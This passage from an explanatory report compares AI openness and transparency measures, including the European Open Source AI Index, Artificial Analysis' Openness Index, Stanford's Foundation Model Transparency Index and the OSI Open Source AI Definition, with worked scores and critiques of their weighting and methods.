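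Without documented training data, Mistral Large 3's scores on older public benchmarks are harder to trust, but anyone can still test the model on newly written questions. Liesenfeld's further claim that real performance evaluation is impossible without documented data is therefore too strong.

### Who grades the models

Anyone can propose a grade. Under the procedure in the 2024 paper, a contributor submits it with a link to evidence from the developer, and a domain expert reviews it before publication. Under the index's *Contribution Guidelines*, contributors report missing models as GitHub issues and submit data as pull requests, which are proposed edits that the maintainers can accept or send back.

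In practice, the team seems to do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms lists pull requests from three people: Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and Dick Blankvoort, a student on the team. On average, issues took about two months to close and pull requests took three days, so someone who supplies a correction may get a much faster result than someone who only reports the error.

The partial grade leaves the most room for judgement. *How Open Are Open Models?*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the 2024 survey, gives an API that requires registration as an example of partial openness, which is easy to check. For training code, the guidelines require only that "some" of it is public, so a developer could get the same grade for releasing one fine-tuning script as for releasing nearly the whole training pipeline. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not report having two people grade the same models independently, which would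 show how often assessors disagree.

Training data is especially difficult to grade. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that they were "only scraping the surface", because even the most open developers in their survey described their data instead of sharing it directly. The current guidelines give an open grade if all the data sources are "open for inspection or shared", so the grade doesn't guarantee that the data can be downloaded. Readers can check this by following the evidence links.

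Those links are one of the index's strengths because they let readers find its mistakes. In December 2025, the index's entry for *Mistral Large 3* relied heavily on evidence about Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023. It cited the older model's preprint and the code for running it, and gave February 2025 as the release date. These errors favoured Mistral, which Liesenfeld accused of open-washing that same month.

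By April 2026, the European Open Source AI Index had corrected the date and noted that it had found no preprint or training code. But the model card link led to MiniMax-M2.5, another company's model. The entry also listed no hardware information, although Mistral had said in its announcement that it trained its model on 3,000 Nvidia H200 processors. That disclosure arguably deserved a partial grade.

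### Are equal weights defensible?

Weighting the dimensions equally is easy to understand and avoids an argument about which matter most, but it is still a judgement about their importance. Among the current 12 dimensions, the two for training data together count for as much as the two for a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper. Some dimensions also overlap, so the index can mark a developer down for withholding its training code and again for lacking code documentation. The Mistral entry, for example, notes "No code, so no documentation".

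The index's dimensions for preprints and peer-reviewed papers can penalise new models. The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training data, code and datasheets, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry listed no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. The entry linked to a repository for the technical report as evidence about the architecture, so much of the information was probably available in another form. Peer review adds some assurance that a developer's account is sound, but it takes time and does not make any part of the model more available.

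The weighting of dimensions can change which of two models ranks higher, as an invented example shows. Both developers release all their model weights and training code, a full model card and a partly open licence. The first also provides code and hardware documentation, a preprint and a peer-reviewed paper, but no training data or datasheet. The second provides all the training data and a datasheet, but none of the first developer's extra documents. If every dimension counts equally, the first model scores 8.5 out of 12 and the second 7.5. If the two data dimensions counted three times as much, the second would lead by 11.5 to 8.5, out of 16.

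Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that other weights may suit other purposes, and suggest giving data more weight when it matters what a model learned from. They also predict that companies will lobby for whichever dimensions are easiest to satisfy. Other communities may have different priorities. MusGO, a framework for music generators that Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues adapted from Opening Up ChatGPT, included a survey of music technology researchers. The European Open Source AI Index reported that respondents considered code, model weights and documentation among the more essential attributes. Anyone who disagrees with the index's scoring weights can calculate a different ranking, because its model scores are downloadable and the underlying grades are on GitHub.

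## The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025), a commercial benchmarking company, launched its Openness Index on December 1, 2025. Unlike the European Open Source AI Index, it also scores closed models. Each model gets points in six categories instead of grades on the 14 dimensions that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse defined. The points add up to a score between 0 and 100.

Artificial Analysis runs a free public website. Its founders, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that the company earns money by selling reports to businesses that are choosing AI products and private benchmarking to companies that build them. Hill-Smith said that "no one pays to be on the website".

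Artificial Analysis works closely with some of the developers it scores. Its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) says it tested that model before the public could, and its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) says it "partnered with NVIDIA" to evaluate the next one. There is no sign that this affected any openness score, and outsiders can check the scores because they depend on what developers have published.

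### The formula and the grades

The index covers a model's weights, its training data and the methodology behind it. Each is worth up to 6 points: 3 for access or disclosure, and 3 for the licence. For methodology, the licence points also depend on how much training code the developer released. Assessors grade pre-training data and post-training data separately and average the results. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* then adds everything up and rescales the total:

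Score = 100 × (weights + average data + methodology) ÷ 18

Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2 gets 0 for access to its pre-training data and 1 for access to its post-training data, which average to 0.5 points for data access.

The specification from Artificial Analysis defines the grades as follows.

| Category | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights: access | Closed, no API | Closed, API hides some output | Closed, API shows all output | Downloadable |
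| Weights: licence | Closed, or no commercial use | Commercial use, attribution required | Commercial use, no attribution, but possibly other limits | No meaningful limits |
| Data: access | No specific sources named | Some detail about sources | All sources described, substantial data released | All training data released |
| Data: licence | No commercial use, or no substantial data released | Commercial use, attribution required | Commercial use, no attribution | No meaningful limits |
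| Methodology: disclosure | Little or nothing | Architecture | Some technical details | All key technical details |
| Methodology: licence and tooling | No training code | Training frameworks named and available for commercial use | Full training code or a guide to the whole process | The same, with commercial use allowed |

The API grades mainly concern reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's API for GPT-5.1 hides the raw steps, so the model gets 1 point for access. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 2 because its API shows all the output.

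To get 1 point for access to pre-training data, a developer must give details such as the names or types of its sources, how it filtered them, and how many tokens came from each. For 2 points, it must describe every source, including those it withholds, and release more than a trillion tokens. The looser threshold for post-training data requires the developer to release enough for others to reuse in training.

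The trillion-token rule favours large models. A developer that trained on 20 trillion tokens can meet it by releasing just over 5% of the data, while one that trained on 900 billion can't meet it and has to release everything to get more than 1 point.

Version 1.0 of the specification appears to be current, although its pages are still marked "preliminary draft". In December 2026, the company's website listed the same criteria, along with two rules that the specification lacks. A model built on another company's model may lose points for what that company withheld. An update gets credit only for disclosures about the update itself, unless the developer declares which parts have not changed.

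The rule on updates may explain why the specification gives GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, 3 points for disclosing its methodology but gives its successor, GLM-4.6, only 1. If the developer changed little and didn't say so, the lower grade reflects that omission more than secrecy about its methods.

### Five worked scores

The specification names example models for most grades, so it is possible to calculate some scores by hand. Asterisks mark grades that are estimates.

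| Model | Weights (access + licence) | Data (access + licence) | Methodology (disclosure + tooling) | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 3 + 3 | 3 + 1 | 3 + 3 | 16 | 89 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 3 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 | 12 | 67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 + 3 | 0 + 0 | 1* + 0* | 7 | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0* | 7 | 39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 + 0 | 0* + 0* | 0* + 0* | 1 | 6 |

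The results for OLMo 3 and Nemotron Nano 9B v2 match the scores Artificial Analysis published at launch. GPT-5.1's estimates are based on the grades for GPT-5. Its score of 6 equals the lowest on the website in December 2026, shared by models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 nano.

The score for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, is less certain because the specification does not grade the model's methodology. The European Open Source AI Index links to a model card that documents the architecture and lists no training code, which suggests 1 point for disclosure and none for tooling. The score would be 33 with no points for disclosure and 44 with 2 points.

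### Adding unlike components

By this calculation, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B have the same score for almost opposite reasons. OpenAI released its model under Apache 2.0 but disclosed nothing specific about the training data. Meta described its data and methods in more detail but used its own licence, with the attribution rule and the 700 million user threshold. OpenAI's model therefore scores 2 points higher on its licence and 2 points lower on data and methodology combined.

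gpt-oss-120b and Llama both score 39, but the score doesn't show which model suits a particular user. gpt-oss-120b is the better choice for a start-up that wants to build a product without consulting a lawyer, while Llama's documentation gives a little more information about where the model's knowledge came from.

*Unbundling AI Openness* (2025), a law article, argues that each component of an AI system has its own spectrum of openness. Anyone who combines these spectra into one score has to decide how much a step on one is worth relative to a step on another, and this index's choices sometimes produce strange results. Meta could raise Llama 3.3's score from 39 to 50 by switching to Apache 2.0, which would take an afternoon's legal work once the company had agreed to it. If Meta instead described all its pre-training data and released more than a trillion tokens of it under an attribution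 licence, the score would rise only to 44.

The podcast's host, swyx, raised a version of this objection with the founders. He doubted that a developer who released a little data had necessarily contributed more than one who worked hard on a strong open-weight model, and said he might adjust the points. Hill-Smith replied that the importance of a contribution is hard to weigh, so the company had tried to define the categories well enough that nobody could dispute where a model belongs. He also wanted to recognise developers who publish everything about a model that isn't especially capable.

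That is a reasonable defence of the grades and of leaving a model's quality out of them, but it doesn't settle how many points each grade should be worth. Two assessors could agree on every grade in the table above and still disagree about whether Llama 3.3 or gpt-oss-120b is more open.

### Points for an API, and points lost to attribution

A closed model can get 2 of the 3 points for access to weights even if nobody outside the company has the weights. Visible reasoning helps people inspect a model's behaviour, so recording it makes sense, but it has little to do with access to weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets no other points according to the specification's examples, so it scores 11, nearly twice GPT-5.1's score.

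These points matter more if the developer of a closed model also publishes a thorough technical report. A closed model whose API shows all output and whose report covers every key detail of the training method would have 5 points and a score of 28. A model with open weights under a non-commercial licence and no disclosure would have 3 points and a score of 17, yet a researcher who needs to study a model's internals could use only the second model. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the extra information providers supply about closed models generally doesn't resolve the main problems those models cause for scientific inference.

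The index is also harsh on attribution requirements. OLMo 3 misses a perfect score only because its training data has a licence that requires users to credit the source. It loses 2 points for this, or 11 on the final scale. Few researchers would consider having to credit Ai2 much of an obstacle, and the Model Openness Framework counts such licences as fully open.

The order of the licence grades is also debatable. A licence that requires only attribution gets 1 point, while one that restricts some uses but doesn't require attribution can get 2. The second licence is plainly worse for a company whose product falls under the restrictions. "Attribution" also can't include every kind of notice, because MIT and Apache 2.0 get full marks even though they require notices.

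Hill-Smith gave a practical explanation in the Latent Space interview, saying that a company doesn't even need to read the terms of a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. This is useful to buyers of AI models, who are among Artificial Analysis' customers, but less relevant to people who want to study the training data.

A developer can lose points by releasing more data, because the licence grade for data depends on the most restrictive licence among the released datasets. If a developer has shared part of its pre-training data without restrictions and then adds a dataset that requires attribution, its licence grade for pre-training data falls from 3 to 1. The total drops by a point unless the addition also raises the access grade.

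### Availability and transparency

Artificial Analysis also publishes two partial scores. Availability, out of 6, covers the weights and their licence. Transparency, out of 12, covers data and methodology. On these scores, gpt-oss-120b has 6 for availability and about 1 for transparency, while Llama 3.3 has 4 and about 3, a difference that the total does not show.

The availability score loses no information at all. A closed model gets no licence points, so it can have at most 2, and any model with 3 or more has downloadable weights:

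- 3 means the licence forbids commercial use.
- 4 means it allows commercial use but requires attribution.
- 5 means it doesn't require attribution but may have other limits.
- 6 means it has no meaningful limits.

A business can therefore use availability as a filter and ignore the total.

Transparency is harder to interpret because it combines data with methodology. A developer could get 6 points by publishing its complete training code and every technical detail while keeping all its data secret, or by releasing all its data under an attribution licence and describing its methods in general terms. The website's leaderboard lists the data grades in separate columns, which are more useful to readers interested in data.

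The company says the index measures openness "without presuming an 'optimal' score" for any situation. It acknowledges that competition and safety can be reasons to withhold information, that regulation may require limits on access, and that some data is suitable for training but not for publication. But readers have reason to treat a higher score as better, because the company's charts label the highest-scoring corner the "most attractive quadrant" and Cameron said in the interview that many people would like to see AI companies try to raise their scores.

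### The leaders in December 2026

Fourteen entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard tied for first place on December 5, 2026, with a score of 89, the same top score as at launch. Each had 6 points for availability and 10 for transparency.

| Developer | Entries with a score of 89 |
| --- | --- |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 7B Think and Instruct; Olmo 3 32B Think; Olmo 3.1 32B Think and Instruct; OLMo 2 7B and 32B; Molmo 7B-D |
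| Institute of Foundation Models | K2 Think V2; K2-V2 at high, medium and low settings |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 8B and 70B Instruct |

They all have full marks for access to data and 1 point for the data's licence, so attribution keeps them from 100.

Molmo 7B-D's score of 3 out of 3 for access to pre-training data looks wrong. Ai2 built this model, which handles images and text, on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. Alibaba has not released Qwen2's pre-training data, so the website's rule on derived models should have lowered Molmo's score. The assessors may have considered only the training that Ai2 did itself.

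NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came next with 83, the same score Nemotron 3 Super received in March. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. Compared with Nano, the 3.5 model gained 1 point for the licence on its weights and 2 for methodology, but none for data, where both models have 2 points for access and 1 for the licence. NVIDIA has been adopting more permissive terms elsewhere too. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that the company released the weights, data and code of Nemotron 3 Ultra under OpenMDW-1.1, a version of the licence that Osborne recommends for the Model Openness Framework.

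Developers already use the index in their marketing. *K2-V2* (2025), from the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, plots Artificial Analysis's openness and performance figures to present K2-V2 as "the only fully open-source model that is both performant and reproducible". The openness score supports only part of that claim. Models from two other developers have the same score, and full marks for data and code show that the materials are public but not that anyone has used them to rebuild the model.

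## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 and gives one point for releasing a model's weights, whereas Artificial Analysis scores individual models and gives a third of its points for the weights and their licence. Nearly all the Transparency Index's other points depend on what a company discloses about its main model and its practices, such as what it pays the people who write training examples. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second in the latest edition although it has not released its main model's weights.

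Stanford CRFM, the centre behind Ecosystem Graphs, hosts the index, and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it. It has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes openness from transparency, terms that people often use interchangeably. Openness means public access to at least a model's weights, and transparency means public access to information.

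### What the 100 indicators ask

Each indicator is a question, with notes on what counts as a sufficient answer and an example of one. The 2025 edition groups the indicators into three domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream | 34 | Acquiring and processing data, computing power, energy and water use, training methods and code, cost |
| Model | 30 | Size and architecture, access, capabilities, risks, safeguards, release |
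| Downstream | 36 | Usage, customers, monitoring after release, rules for the model and its users, accountability |

The indicator for open weights is the simplest: "Are the model's weights openly released?" Another is "How are employees developing and deploying the model organized internally?" A company can answer that one with an organisation chart, which does not affect whether outsiders can inspect, adapt or reproduce the model.

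A third indicator covers whether a third party has "direct access to the data used to build the model." A company can earn the point without giving the public access. IBM was the only company to earn it, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, says IBM gives access to external entities such as auditors. This is useful oversight, but a researcher who wants to search the data for benchmark questions can't assume it is available to download.

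Each indicator earns a company either one point or none. A company can get the point without having the information. For example, if only its cloud provider knows how much energy a training run used, the company can say so and name the provider. It generally also gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and it explains that clearly.

This rule probably explains why Writer got full marks for usage data, which includes an indicator on the amount of usage, even though Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model. Writer had told the researchers that it lacked information from the businesses that deploy its models.

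### From evidence to a score

In April 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. The choice of flagship should reflect the company's spending, the model's capabilities and its effect on society. Nonprofits and universities were not eligible, so Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose models rank at the top of other trackers, are not in the index.

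Seven companies agreed to write reports. Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The researchers wrote reports themselves for six companies they considered too significant to leave out. They searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. They also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same kinds of official source. The agent found information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information that people had found on an average of eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed its findings and decided every score themselves.

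Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. This check on the scoring is a clear advantage over the European Open Source AI Index, which reports no such test of its grades.

Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Long email exchanges and meetings often followed. Companies corrected or expanded their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, gained 19 points. The researchers sent the final reports to the companies for validation before publishing them.

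### The December 2025 results

The table combines the 2025 results with the same companies' earlier scores. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes the reports behind the 2025 scores and lists who wrote each one.

| Company | 2025 flagship | Weights | Who wrote the 2025 report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | – | 56 | 72 |
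| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 54 | 60 | 31 |
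| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | – | – | 14 |

The mean score for 2025 is 40.69, which appears as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 on the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which differ from the scores in the table, but only the table's scores produce the published mean.

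Companies disclosed least about how they built their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, and Midjourney and Mistral got none. Eight of the 13 companies got no points on the five indicators for training data properties such as size and mix of languages. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks it reported.

IBM got all 34 upstream points. It was the only company to release code that others could use to train and run its model, and the only one to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it. IBM and Writer were the only companies to say what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer reported $7–8 million, mostly for computing.

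### Do open weights go with transparency?

The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50.0 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 34.9. Stanford CRFM concludes from this that openness correlates with transparency but "isn't sufficient for" it.

IBM accounts for most of the difference. The other four open-weight developers averaged 38.8, only about 4 points above the closed group. Leaving out IBM alone is a little unfair, because Writer also raises the closed group's average. With both companies left out, the open group leads by 9 points. But the median closed-weight developer scored 37, while the median open-weight developer scored 32. In the previous edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found the median open developer 5.5 points ahead.

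A company's main customers may affect its transparency score more than whether it releases model weights. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon mainly serve businesses, and they averaged 68. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. Among the other nine companies, scores were nearly the same with or without open weights: the three with open weights averaged 29.7 and the six without averaged 28.0. Thirteen companies are too few to reliably separate the effect of customer type from the effect of releasing weights.

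IBM and AI21 Labs were already disclosing a lot before they had open-weight flagships, which also counts against the idea that releasing weights made them transparent. They offered their 2024 flagships only through APIs, yet scored 64 and 75. Of the six open-weight developers in that edition, only the group behind the coding model StarCoder scored higher.

The gap also varies widely by area. The table shows the average share of available points earned in six areas, calculated from the published results.

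| Area | Five open-weight developers | The same without IBM | Eight closed-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model information | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| Computing power | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Data properties | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Model safeguards | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Usage data | 20% | 5% | 28% |

The link is strongest for model information, which includes size and architecture. A developer that posts its weights has little reason to keep those details secret, since anyone who downloads the files can work them out. Releasing weights reveals much less about the training data, and the open developers' lead in that area is small when IBM is excluded.

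Closed-weight developers disclosed more about safeguards, monitoring and usage. This may be partly because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, while one that publishes the weights often can't. But DeepSeek and Alibaba got no points for monitoring after release, which also covers simple disclosures such as how outsiders can report a flaw.

Strong evidence supports the claim that open weights do not ensure transparency. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are among the best-known open-weight developers, and each scored less than a third of the index's points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also examined 16 notable open model releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

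The other half of the finding, that open-weight developers tend to be more transparent, is weaker. They do score higher on average, but mainly because of two companies and facts that anyone can learn from the weights. Stanford HAI also cautions against assuming that a developer with open weights will be transparent in other ways.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 41 about a year and a half later. Most of that drop has causes other than companies becoming more secretive.

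The largest reason the average score fell between 2024 and 2025 is that the set of companies changed. The five developers scored in 2024 but not in 2025 averaged about 63, while the four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

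The questions also became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones. Under the old rules, a company could get a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pre-training. The researchers did not also score the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators, so nobody can say how many points companies lost because of the stricter questions.

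In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted (74%) wrote their own reports, compared with seven of 23 (30%) in 2025. A company can use its report to publish facts that no outsider could find, and such new information added an average of 14.2 points to the 2024 scores. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54, compared with 25 for the others.

Companies that decline to take part may also be more secretive, so the missing reports do not explain that whole gap. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as the weights, the terms of use or a change log. Writing a report should make little difference to scores on these indicators, yet the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 out of six and the others averaged 3.5.

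Some companies did become less transparent in ways that the new method can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens for its earlier flagship but gave no figure for the new one. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Mistral's score fell partly because its flagship model changed, from Mistral 7B in 2024, which has open weights, to Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, which does not. Mistral also released Mistral Large 3 with open weights a week before the 2025 index came out. A single flagship can't represent a company that releases the weights of some models and withholds those of others.

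### Six companies over three editions

AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in every edition. Their average score rose from about 36 in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025. All six companies' scores rose and then fell, but by very different amounts. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

The rise in scores from 2023 to 2024, like the later fall, partly reflects a change in method rather than in company behaviour. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the 2023 edition, but asked the companies to supply it for 2024. AI21 Labs went from 25 to 75 on the same 100 questions and the same model, Jurassic-2. Outsiders' access to the model's weights had not changed, but the company had published its first model card and disclosed facts such as the carbon emissions from training. OpenAI, which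 was also scored on the same model both times, gained one point for GPT-4.

Even so, the 2024 reports made new information public, including from companies that had previously said very little. Bommasani and colleagues also found that some companies took part because customers had asked about transparency. This is reasonable evidence that the index influenced what companies published, though the researchers acknowledge it is hard to establish why a company changes its practices.

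### EleutherAI's objections and the replies

EleutherAI, the research group that released Pythia, published a criticism of the first edition. Its writers had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought the index had treated that model unfairly. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85%, up from the index's 53%. Their ties to BLOOMZ are a reason to treat the new score with caution, but they don't affect the arguments about the method.

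EleutherAI's complaint that the index counts every indicator equally is persuasive. By its count, releasing the weights and the training data was worth only three points out of 100, although many researchers consider these the most important things a developer can release. The index's researchers replied that open weights helped a developer on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released, had received five of those six points.

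The 2025 edition still weights every indicator equally, which is defensible for a broad survey of corporate disclosure but makes the total score a poor guide for someone who wants to adapt or reproduce a model. Open weights, training code, outside access to the training data and a replicable description of that data are worth four points in total, fewer than a company can get by explaining its acceptable use policy.

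EleutherAI also argued that the questions suited companies that host models and made little sense for research projects. The collaboration behind BLOOMZ could not count the users of a model that anyone could download, and it lost points for not stating this. The index's researchers had told the critics that a developer could get points on data protection by stating that it did not store or sell user data. Bommasani and colleagues later acknowledged that their scoring had no option for questions that did not apply. The 2025 edition partly addresses the objection by giving points for naming whoever holds missing information and by leaving out developers that are not companies.

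The index's researchers check whether a developer's statement answers the question, but they usually cannot check whether it is true. For example, nobody outside IBM can confirm that Granite cost $10 million. EleutherAI pointed out that without the weights and training data, outsiders must take many of a developer's claims on trust. Bommasani and colleagues count only public statements, partly so that anyone can repeat the scoring. This guards against careless scoring more than against false statements, although a company takes a risk when it publishes a false figure under its own name.

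The critics' last major worry was that companies would write documents just to score well on the index. They called the index a "pay-to-win game" in which a large company could hire people to produce documents that matched the questions and helped nobody. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had already warned that developers could gain points by adding minor details on easy indicators, and it advised readers to use the scores alongside other measures of a company's practices.

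There is some evidence that the index both improves transparency and encourages box-ticking. Wan and colleagues observed that almost every IBM answer copied the format of the examples they had supplied. But IBM also released training code and gave outsiders access to its data, which required more than careful writing. Companies that did not want to disclose something often refused. Google would not say how much computing it used for Gemini, arguing that competitors could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods. Empty answers should score lower under the stricter 2025 questions, although companies still received the criteria and sample answers before they wrote their reports.

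A high score is also not evidence that a company behaves well, because a company can get a point for clearly describing a weak policy. The 2023 edition acknowledged that readers might confuse transparency with responsibility, and that companies might use disclosure to deflect closer scrutiny. It argued that outsiders need the information before they can judge the practices.

The researchers have ties to some of the companies they score. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, and the Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that they finalised the scores before Klyman's move and that the partnerships did not affect the results. Readers who doubt a score can compare the company's published report with the criterion.

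No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year, but it covers the 2025 results. The latest scores therefore describe models such as Claude 4 and Llama 4, and what the companies had disclosed by late 2025. The researchers expect the next edition to show more disclosure about training data, because the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of that data and the 2025 indicators already follow the official template.

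## Yes-or-no definitions from the Open Source Initiative and the EU AI Act

Some decisions have only two possible outcomes, so whoever makes them needs a threshold. For example, a company can't determine from a transparency score of 41 out of 100 whether it must appoint a legal representative in the European Union. Thresholds also help people who combine many components in one product. If a label guarantees the same rights for every component that carries it, they don't have to study each licence separately.

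Under a threshold, a near miss counts the same as a complete failure, and a developer who has just met it gains nothing by releasing more. The best threshold also depends on its purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is meant to identify systems that anyone can study and change. The European Union's AI Act sets a different test for exempting developers from some of its paperwork.

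### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (2024) announced version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 at All Things Open, an industry conference. Its software definition already required source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for an AI system.

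Under the definition, an open-source AI system must give people four freedoms:

- to use the system for any purpose, without asking permission;
- to study how it works and inspect its components;
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- to share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

People can't exercise these freedoms without suitable materials, so the definition also lists what a developer must provide:

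- **Weights:** the model's parameters, under terms the initiative approves. Intermediate checkpoints appear only as an example of what a developer might include.
- **Code:** the complete source code for training and running the system, under approved licences. This includes the code that filtered the data and the settings for the training run.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, also under approved terms.

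The definition applies equally to systems, models and weights, so a developer that calls only its weights open source must still provide the code and data information behind them. By this standard, Mistral was wrong to call Mistral Large 3 open source, because it disclosed nothing about the training data.

The Open Source Initiative's requirements don't match any class of the Model Openness Framework, though the initiative describes them as a bar laid across those classes. Its checklist requires data-preprocessing code, which the framework requires only for its highest class. But the checklist treats model cards and evaluation results as optional, while the framework requires them even for its lowest class. A model could therefore meet the initiative's definition without qualifying for any of the framework's classes.

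### What counts as data information

The definition doesn't require developers to publish all their training data, although The Verge's headline *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024) could suggest otherwise. The initiative's FAQ divides training data into four kinds, each with its own requirement.

| Kind of data | Example | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
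| Open | An encyclopedia under an open licence | Share it |
| Public | Web pages that anyone can read | Give full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | A newspaper archive for sale | Give full details of where to get it, even if there is a fee |
| Unshareable | Patients' medical records | Describe it in detail |

The duty to share open data is in these answers but not in the definition itself. The definition requires a complete description of all the data, a list of the publicly available data, and a list of the data that third parties can supply. The difference could matter for data that a developer created and never published. Suppose a company pays contractors to write training examples and owns the rights to them. The initiative's answers count "all legally shareable data" among the materials people need to modify a system, so the company should publish the examples. The definition,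 read literally, seems to let the company describe them instead.

### Which models passed

While the Open Source Initiative was developing its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. Five passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder, and Google's T5. The initiative thinks BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the licences or other legal terms.

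Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The initiative's explanation for all four is that they lack required components, have incompatible terms, or both. Mixtral has an Apache 2.0 licence and Phi-2 now has an MIT licence, so their main problem must be missing components. Llama 2 lacks components and has incompatible terms.

The initiative does not regard these results as certifications. It reviews legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it approves software licences without reviewing software projects. This works well for software because it is usually easy to check whether a program's source code is available under an approved licence. It works less well for AI, where someone has to judge whether a description of the data is good enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system. In its 2024 announcement, the initiative anticipated public evaluations led by the community,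 but two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and there is no official judge to settle the disagreement.

Version 1.0 of the definition is still current, and the menu on the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a page from December 1, links to it. A revision is possible, since the organization's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported in November on the first in a series of meetings about the definition's future.

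### Should open-source AI include the training data?

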